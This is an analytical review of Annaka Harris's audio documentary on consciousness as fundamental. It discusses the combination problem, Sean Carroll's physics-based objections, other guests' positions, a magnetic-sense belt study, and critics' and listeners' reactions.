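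Other philosophers have proposed similar views. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* discusses two that have no subjects at the basic level, Miri Albahari's perennialism and Sam Coleman's panqualityism. Harris's proposal is less unusual than it may seem, and it helps with James's argument because, if there are no small subjects, nobody has to explain how they combine into a big one.

But experiences still come in separate groups. Your toothache is not part of my experience, even if neither of us is a self. Chalmers points out that any view that eliminates subjects still leaves streams of experience, and we can ask how small streams combine into a larger one, just as we did with subjects. He doubts that this question is much easier. He also lists related problems that remain, such as why a person's experience has a boundary and how a few basic kinds of experience could produce every colour, sound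 and smell.

Memory may explain why a person can later report the toothache and the sound of rain together, but not why that person experiences both together now, while someone else in the room experiences only the rain. Harris's remark about the abacus suggests a different explanation, that integration joins experiences. But then she needs to say how much integration is enough. She rejected the emergence view partly because every proposed starting point for consciousness looked arbitrary, and she now faces a very similar question about where many experiences become one.

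In his direct reply to Harris, Goff poses a dilemma. If the experiences of a brain's particles can explain the experience of the whole brain, as chemistry explains why water is liquid, somebody has to show how, which is the combination problem again. If they can't, and the particles already account for everything the body does, then the brain-level experience has no effect on behaviour, and the thoughts Goff had while writing his reply would have made no difference to the words he typed.

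Harris may find that less alarming than he does, since she suspects that consciousness doesn't cause behaviour. But her view is awkward for someone who relies on people's reports of their experiences. If an experience plays no part in producing a report, it is hard to see why the report should be a good guide to the experience.

### Machines made of different matter

Harris told Audible that she thinks about artificial intelligence less than people assume. If consciousness is fundamental, AI systems involve experience, but so do grass and the atoms in a table. The interesting question would be what kind of experience each involves. She expects the kind of experience to depend on what a system is made of rather than how it behaves. Since computers are made of very different matter from brains, their experiences would probably be unrecognisable to us.

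This would make human-like speech misleading. When a person says that their arm hurts, we understand because we have had similar feelings. A robot might say the same words while feeling something completely different, or something that has nothing to do with its arm. We would be right that the robot felt something, but we couldn't rely on our own feelings to understand what it was.

Harris offered Carroll the premise about matter as a guess, and it is shaky. Her *Nautilus* essay points out that the particles in our bodies are indistinguishable from those in the Sun. The same is true of the particles in a computer chip. If brains and chips feel different, it must be because their particles are arranged differently. Treating consciousness as fundamental doesn't settle which aspect of the arrangement matters. Harris may think that the chemistry matters most, but someone else could say that the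 pattern of information processing does, in which case a machine that closely copied a brain's processing might feel much as we do.

### New senses as a way of doing science

Harris suggests that scientists next work on "experiential science", her term for tools that let people feel systems and forces they can't naturally perceive. She starts from David Eagleman's work, which has mostly helped blind and deaf people take in information through another sense. Sensory addition goes further by giving people a sense that humans don't normally have.

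Her favourite example is a belt that vibrates to indicate magnetic north. She interviewed people who had worn one and described one man's experience to Big Think. He felt he had gained a completely new sense of direction, which became as hard to ignore as somebody wearing a shirt the same colour as his. Moving through space could feel pleasant or unpleasant, as a sound or a smell can, and he came to love walking up spiral staircases.

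Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück published the best-known early study of such a belt in 2005. Four people wore the belt for six weeks, and the researchers tested their navigation and asked what the belt felt like. The wearers learned to use the signal, which improved their performance, but only two reported that the quality of their experience had changed. The man Harris describes was therefore probably one of the more responsive users, though four participants are too few to show how common his experience is.

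Harris has two uses in mind for new senses. One is to help scientists think. She imagines physicists sharing Einstein's feel for general relativity as an experience, without needing language and mathematics. The other is to help us judge what else is conscious. Two people can discuss red because both have seen it, and we believe our pets are conscious because we have enough in common with them. If people could somehow share experiences with a plant, they might become as confident that it is conscious as they are about each other.

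The first use is plausible, at least in a modest form, because people often understand a system better once they have a feel for it. The second has a problem that better equipment wouldn't fix. The belt gives its wearer a human experience of north, which the wearer's own brain produces. It doesn't reveal what being a magnetic field feels like, or whether it feels like anything. A device that passed a Venus flytrap's electrical signals to somebody's skin would have the same limitation. The person would feel something new, and might well start to believe that the flytrap felt something too, but they would have the same sensation whether or not the flytrap was conscious.

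The proposal is also surprising because Harris has spent so long showing that our intuitions about consciousness mislead us. She defends it by saying that intuition is all we have for deciding where consciousness is, so we should try to get better intuitions. But a new intuition needs some independent check, as with the plants she imagined as small animals. She grants that she can't imagine how anyone could know conclusively. She also told Carroll that she likes research that will be useful whether or not consciousness is fundamental, and a belt that helps people find their way would be useful in either case.

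## Where guests, reviewers and listeners agree and disagree with her

When Harris recorded Carroll for the documentary, she wanted him to talk her out of her view. He had another chance in 2025, on his own podcast, where he told her in a friendly way that her view offended him "to the very core". He also asked her a specific question and she answered it, which makes their conversation the fullest public test of her argument.

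### Carroll's dilemma

Carroll thinks that anyone who calls consciousness fundamental should first say whether it changes how matter behaves. If it does, the known laws of physics are wrong somewhere, and the person should say where. If it doesn't, every atom in a human body would move in exactly the same way without it, and people would still say that they are in love or in pain.

Harris replied that the laws stay as they are, and that she would drop any of her thought experiments that contradicted well-established physics. Carroll then asked if everything he does, including his reports of love and pain, would be the same whether or not her picture is true. She said "mostly yes".

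Carroll explains in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) that changing the laws would be very hard. Physicists have a well-tested theory of the particles and forces in everyday matter, called the Core Theory. Experiments have confirmed it for energy transfers of up to 10^11 electron volts, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10^2 electron volts. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion for brains to fall outside it. The complexity of brains also gives little reason to expect the theory to fail there, because a brain is practically empty space by the standards of particle physics.

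Someone could still propose that feelings affect matter. In quantum mechanics, the probability of an outcome *a* is |ψ_a|², where ψ_a is the part of the wave function that corresponds to that outcome. Carroll imagines replacing this with p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a), where M_a is something mental. Such a rule could speed up or slow down chemical reactions in a brain but go undetected in laboratory experiments whose equipment isn't conscious. But a serious theory would have to specify what M is, how it changes and what f is.

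Giving particles moods of their own is worse, because it conflicts with experiment. An electron has two spin states, and the number of possible states affects how often electrons scatter in collisions. If electrons could also be happy or sad, the measured rates would be different. Harris avoids this problem because she thinks experience has exactly the structure physicists have already found.

Even if the laws stay the same, Harris expects her hypothesis to change scientists' perspective and lead them to questions that nobody can predict now. She compares this change to learning that the Earth isn't flat, which makes little difference to most of her day but makes her feel that she lives in a different universe from people who thought it was flat. The hypothesis would also raise new moral questions if feeling turned out to be a very deep part of nature.

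Carroll liked part of this answer. He has often said that two formulations of one theory can make all the same predictions and still suggest different ways to extend it. He also gave Harris credit for answering a question that certain other panpsychists had refused to answer, though she objected to the word "other" because it implied she was a panpsychist. He didn't accept that consciousness is fundamental.

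Physics has good historical examples of what Carroll describes. Physicists can write Newton's mechanics in terms of forces or in terms of a quantity called action, and Richard Feynman later built a version of quantum mechanics on the action. But Feynman had different mathematics to work with. Because Harris doesn't change the mathematics, it is less clear what a physicist who agreed with her would do differently. She suggested that her view could take many-worlds in new directions, but didn't say which ones.

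The flat-Earth comparison is even weaker, because people could see evidence that the Earth is round, and Harris's hypothesis has no comparable evidence so far. The Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon, and the hulls of ships sailing away disappear before their masts. Harris herself mentions that observations of the sky gave people the first clue.

Her point about morality is stronger. Whether a plant can suffer would matter even if the answer changed nothing in physics. But we could know that everything feels something and still not know which things suffer.

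### Reports that feelings don't cause

Harris suggested to Carroll that consciousness might not cause anything, but this creates a problem for her evidence. If feelings cause nothing, someone with a bad tooth would say "my tooth hurts" even without the pain, and a version of Harris with no inner life would have recorded the same eleven hours about the mystery of felt experience.

Philosophers call such a creature a zombie. In his 2021 paper, Carroll points out that a zombie would look inward, sincerely report that it was conscious and be wrong, so looking inward can't assure us that we aren't zombies. But people came to think that physics leaves something out only because they looked inward and found experiences. Carroll concludes that the position undermines itself. On this view, he writes, a person is effectively a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff" that they can never look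 inside, because what they learned would change their behaviour.

This problem is more serious for Harris than for most people. She told Carroll that we are "completely reliant on report" when we study consciousness, and much of her evidence is what meditators, surgical patients and the man with the magnetic belt said they felt. If feelings cause nothing, she needs another reason to trust these reports.

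She didn't reply to this in the conversation, but she has two possible replies. One is that the same brain process could produce both the feeling and the report. A flash of lightning doesn't cause thunder, but it is a reliable sign of thunder because one electrical discharge produces both. However, people have seen and heard many storms, and nobody has checked reports against feelings in the same way. Even my memory that my words matched my feelings is stored in my brain, and it would be there without the feelings.

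Goff offers a better reply in *Putting Consciousness First*. He says Carroll wrongly pictures a mental property alongside a physical one. For Goff, electric charge is a form of consciousness, so whenever charge moves a particle, consciousness moves it. Harris can say the same, since she too identifies matter with experience. Pain could then help produce the words "my tooth hurts", as long as she can answer Goff's question about how a person's experience relates to that of their particles.

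She would also have to stop suggesting that consciousness may cause nothing, because if matter is consciousness and matter causes things, then consciousness causes things.

Even this reply doesn't fully answer Carroll. Under the same equations, people would say the same words even if charge were something that nobody feels. Goff has a point that treating behaviour as all there is to explain begs the question. But Harris and Carroll both expect people to describe their experiences exactly as they do now, so we can't use those descriptions to decide which of them is right.

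### What other guests have published

Several guests wrote for the 2021 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that included Harris's paper on the combination problem. Goff and Moran summarise each position in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, their introduction to the issue. The papers are older than the documentary, and some of the writers may have changed their minds, but the papers are a better guide to their views than their agreement to be interviewed.

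Goff, the panpsychist, is probably the closest to Harris. But in his replies to critics, he says that a whole brain may have causal powers that nobody could predict from its particles. Harris's answer to Carroll rules out this possibility, which philosophers call strong emergence. If brains have such powers, a superintelligence that knew the state of every particle and applied the Core Theory would be wrong about where some of the particles in Goff's brain ended up.

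Goff says his proposal would add to physics without modifying it. Carroll says strong emergence is incompatible with the framework behind the Core Theory, and he seems to be right, because the theory already predicts where the particles will go. But an advantage of Goff's proposal is that neuroscientists could eventually find evidence for or against it. They are still far from doing so, since each pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

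Lee Smolin takes experience as seriously as Harris does but draws the opposite conclusion about physics. According to Goff and Moran, he and his co-authors agree with Carroll that physicists would have to rewrite physics if consciousness were fundamental. Carroll therefore concludes that consciousness isn't fundamental, while Smolin's group tries to rewrite physics. In *Physics, Time and Qualia* (2021), Cortes, Smolin and Verde define a quantum event as a process in which something indefinite becomes definite. From this they build a picture in which time is fundamental and qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are real and affect what happens.

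Smolin had already connected qualia with time in *Temporal naturalism* (2013). He argued that an experience exists only in the present moment. In a "block universe", where past, present and future all exist equally, nothing about a moment in itself makes it the present one. He concluded that the block universe leaves out something real. A critic could reply that every moment seems present to whoever is in it, so the experience of "now" doesn't single out one moment.

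Carlo Rovelli can sound like an ally of Harris, but he doesn't endorse genuine panpsychism. In *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021), he says that modern physics partly vindicates the panpsychist idea of continuity between minds and the rest of nature, because physical things too have properties only from the perspective of other things. But he thinks this undermines the motivation for genuine panpsychism. *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2024) quotes him calling his view "a very mild form of panpsychism" and then adding that perhaps it isn't panpsychism, since nothing about these relations is specifically mental. He is blunter in *Helgoland*, where he says that one might as well argue that every atom in a bicycle is a "proto-cyclist" (quoted in the blog post *Carlo Rovelli vs Panpsychism*, 2024).

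In 2026 Rovelli went further and rejected the question that Harris starts from. Boing Boing's *Physicist says the 'hard problem of consciousness' isn't real* describes his essay for the magazine *Noema*. He writes that he takes a broken bicycle to a mechanic, not a particle physicist, although physics governs every bolt, and that many things are hard to reduce neatly to physics but are still natural. In a passage quoted in the Berggruen Institute's *There is a soul but not a transcendent one*, he attributes the apparent gap between mind and matter to the initial mistake of placing the person who knows things outside the world they know about.

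Harris could answer that we understand roughly how a bicycle chain results from its atoms, but have no such understanding of the experience of blue. Rovelli's example doesn't really address that difference. Still, she draws on his physics to support her view, a use he has argued against.

Anil Seth's disagreement is more practical. According to Goff and Moran, he rejects panpsychism as untestable and therefore unfruitful. He would rather work on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control particular features of experience by studying the brain and body. Goff replies that materialism isn't testable either, because experiments only establish which brain states go with which experiences, and both sides accept those results. That seems fair as a point about which view is ultimately true, but Seth is also asking what researchers can do next, and his approach gives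 them plenty to work on.

Christof Koch is sympathetic to panpsychism but, like Seth, insists on experiments. He defends integrated information theory, according to which, roughly, a system is conscious if it has more integrated information than its parts. The theory implies that consciousness is very widespread, but also gives an exact condition for when a system has it. Harris says every proposed starting point for consciousness looks arbitrary, so she needs to explain what is wrong with this one.

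Donald Hoffman goes further than Harris. He thinks networks of conscious agents underlie the physical world, and that evolution shaped our senses to keep us alive, not to show us what is there. In her notes for chapter 9, which a Goodreads reviewer copied out, Harris names his theory as one of two that give her hope. The other is Sara Walker and Lee Cronin's assembly theory, which is about life, not consciousness.

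In a three-hour discussion for Harris's series, Goff objected to Hoffman that if we can't trust our senses because they evolved for survival, we shouldn't trust our ability to read other people's feelings from their faces either, since it also evolved. We would then have no good reason to think that crying people are sad. Goff also points out that Hoffman's agents would have to reproduce all the successful predictions of physics, which he calls a Herculean task. Harris has less of this work to do, because she says that physics already describes the experiences.

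The only source for Brian Greene's view is Harris, who told Carroll that Greene basically agrees with him but now finds consciousness more mysterious than he did earlier in his career.

### Reviews and endorsements

Professional reviews were favorable and mostly about the listening experience. AudioFile's short review of April 2025 praised the "pleasantly chatty" interviews, Harris's command of her subject and the tasteful sound effects, such as people playing tennis. It didn't discuss whether she is right. Booklist called the documentary an excellent example of an audio-exclusive book in a starred review quoted by AudiobooksNow.

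Maria Popova's essay in The Marginalian, from 3 April 2025, is the most enthusiastic response. She counts *Lights On* among "the finest listening hours of a lifetime" and admires Harris for avoiding both mysticism and unimaginative materialism. Popova conveys well why the idea appeals to people, but she doesn't test it. For example, she repeats Harris's overstatement that most physicists now agree that space is emergent.

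Some of the praise comes from two of the documentary's guests, Goff and Zoë Schlanger, whose endorsements appear on AudiobooksNow. Goff calls it one of the most enjoyable and thought-provoking explorations of the subject he has come across, and Schlanger calls it "the primer in consciousness studies that we all needed". Neither endorses Harris's conclusion, and Goff had already published his objections to part of it. The author Susan Cain, who isn't a guest, comes closer to endorsing the conclusion when she predicts that the theory "will come to seem entirely plausible".

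Sam Harris interviewed his wife for his podcast a week after the release and followed the conversation with an excerpt from chapter 5. The episode was good publicity, but it isn't an independent assessment.

### What listeners liked and disliked

Most listeners who rated the documentary liked it. On 29 March 2026, it averaged almost exactly 4 out of 5 across 567 Goodreads ratings.

| Stars | Ratings | Share |
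| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 186 | 33% |
| 4 | 234 | 41% |
| 3 | 112 | 20% |
| 2 | 26 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 | 2% |

Audible's British site had only 18 ratings on 7 May 2025, 11 of them five-star. People who choose eleven hours of audio about consciousness are presumably already keen on the subject, so their ratings are weak evidence of what anyone else would think.

The written comments are more divided than the ratings. Admirers mention Harris's curiosity, the range of guests and the long reading list. Quite a few reviewers, including some who gave high marks, say they didn't understand much of it. One five-star reviewer on Goodreads remained unconvinced that consciousness is fundamental but had become much more willing to consider it, which is roughly what Harris says she wants.

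The most common serious complaint is that the documentary has a lot of philosophy and not much science. An Audible listener titled a two-star review "Nice discussion but no science". A Goodreads reviewer called the theory unfalsifiable, and a commenter on Carroll's podcast page complained that Harris wouldn't make any testable predictions. Another Audible reviewer thinks consciousness goes down to the level of molecules and still found the documentary embarrassing, so the complaint doesn't come only from people who dislike the conclusion.

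Luke Roelofs, a philosopher sympathetic to panpsychism, has a good answer for panpsychists in general when critics demand a prediction. In *Is Panpsychism at Odds with Science?*, Roelofs (2021) says that panpsychism isn't a scientific hypothesis but doesn't conflict with science either. On this view, expecting a prediction from panpsychism is a bit like expecting one from materialism. Harris can't use this answer so easily, because she wants the question to stay within the sciences. With her experiential science, she tries to meet the demand, but it doesn't yet include an experiment whose result would count against her view.

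Several listeners also felt that she had decided on her conclusion in advance. They have some grounds for this, because in her 2020 *Nautilus* essay, nearly five years before the release, she had already described consciousness as a field that exists everywhere. But two Goodreads reviewers recall her putting her confidence at only about 60–40, which suggests she was still open to other answers. She sounded surer on Rich Roll's podcast in 2025, saying she was "becoming convinced".

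Some critics misread Harris. One commenter on Carroll's page objected that she wants to overturn fundamental physics, although she had just told Carroll that she would leave its laws unchanged. An Audible reviewer compared her view to solipsism, the idea that a person can be sure only of their own mind. Harris is suggesting that there is far more experience in the world than we think, which is nearly the opposite.

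Two objections from an early Goodreads reviewer are more interesting. The reviewer argued that evolution eliminates wasteful traits, so consciousness wouldn't have lasted if it did nothing. This isn't decisive, because useless by-products of evolution can also last. The sound of a heartbeat does nothing for the body, for example, but a heart can't pump without making it. The reviewer also asked how processes without consciousness could let people plan for the future or cooperate over many years. Harris's example of running from a bear doesn't answer this, because it involves a quick reaction rather than a plan.

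The reviewer's other objection starts from Harris's claim that the self and our sense of conscious will are illusions. If they are, the reviewer asked, why shouldn't consciousness be one too? Harris's natural answer is that a person can have the illusion of a self when no self exists, but an illusion of experience would itself be an experience.

The philosopher Keith Frankish would reject that answer. In his paper for the 2021 issue, he argues that nothing has the qualities we seem to find in experience, and that materialism becomes much easier to accept once we admit this. A brain could represent such qualities without anything having them, much as it can represent a pink elephant. Goff replies that representing the redness of red is just as hard to describe in the language of physics as the redness itself. Frankish and Harris both think that introspection misleads us about the self, but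 Harris trusts it as evidence that she is having an experience.
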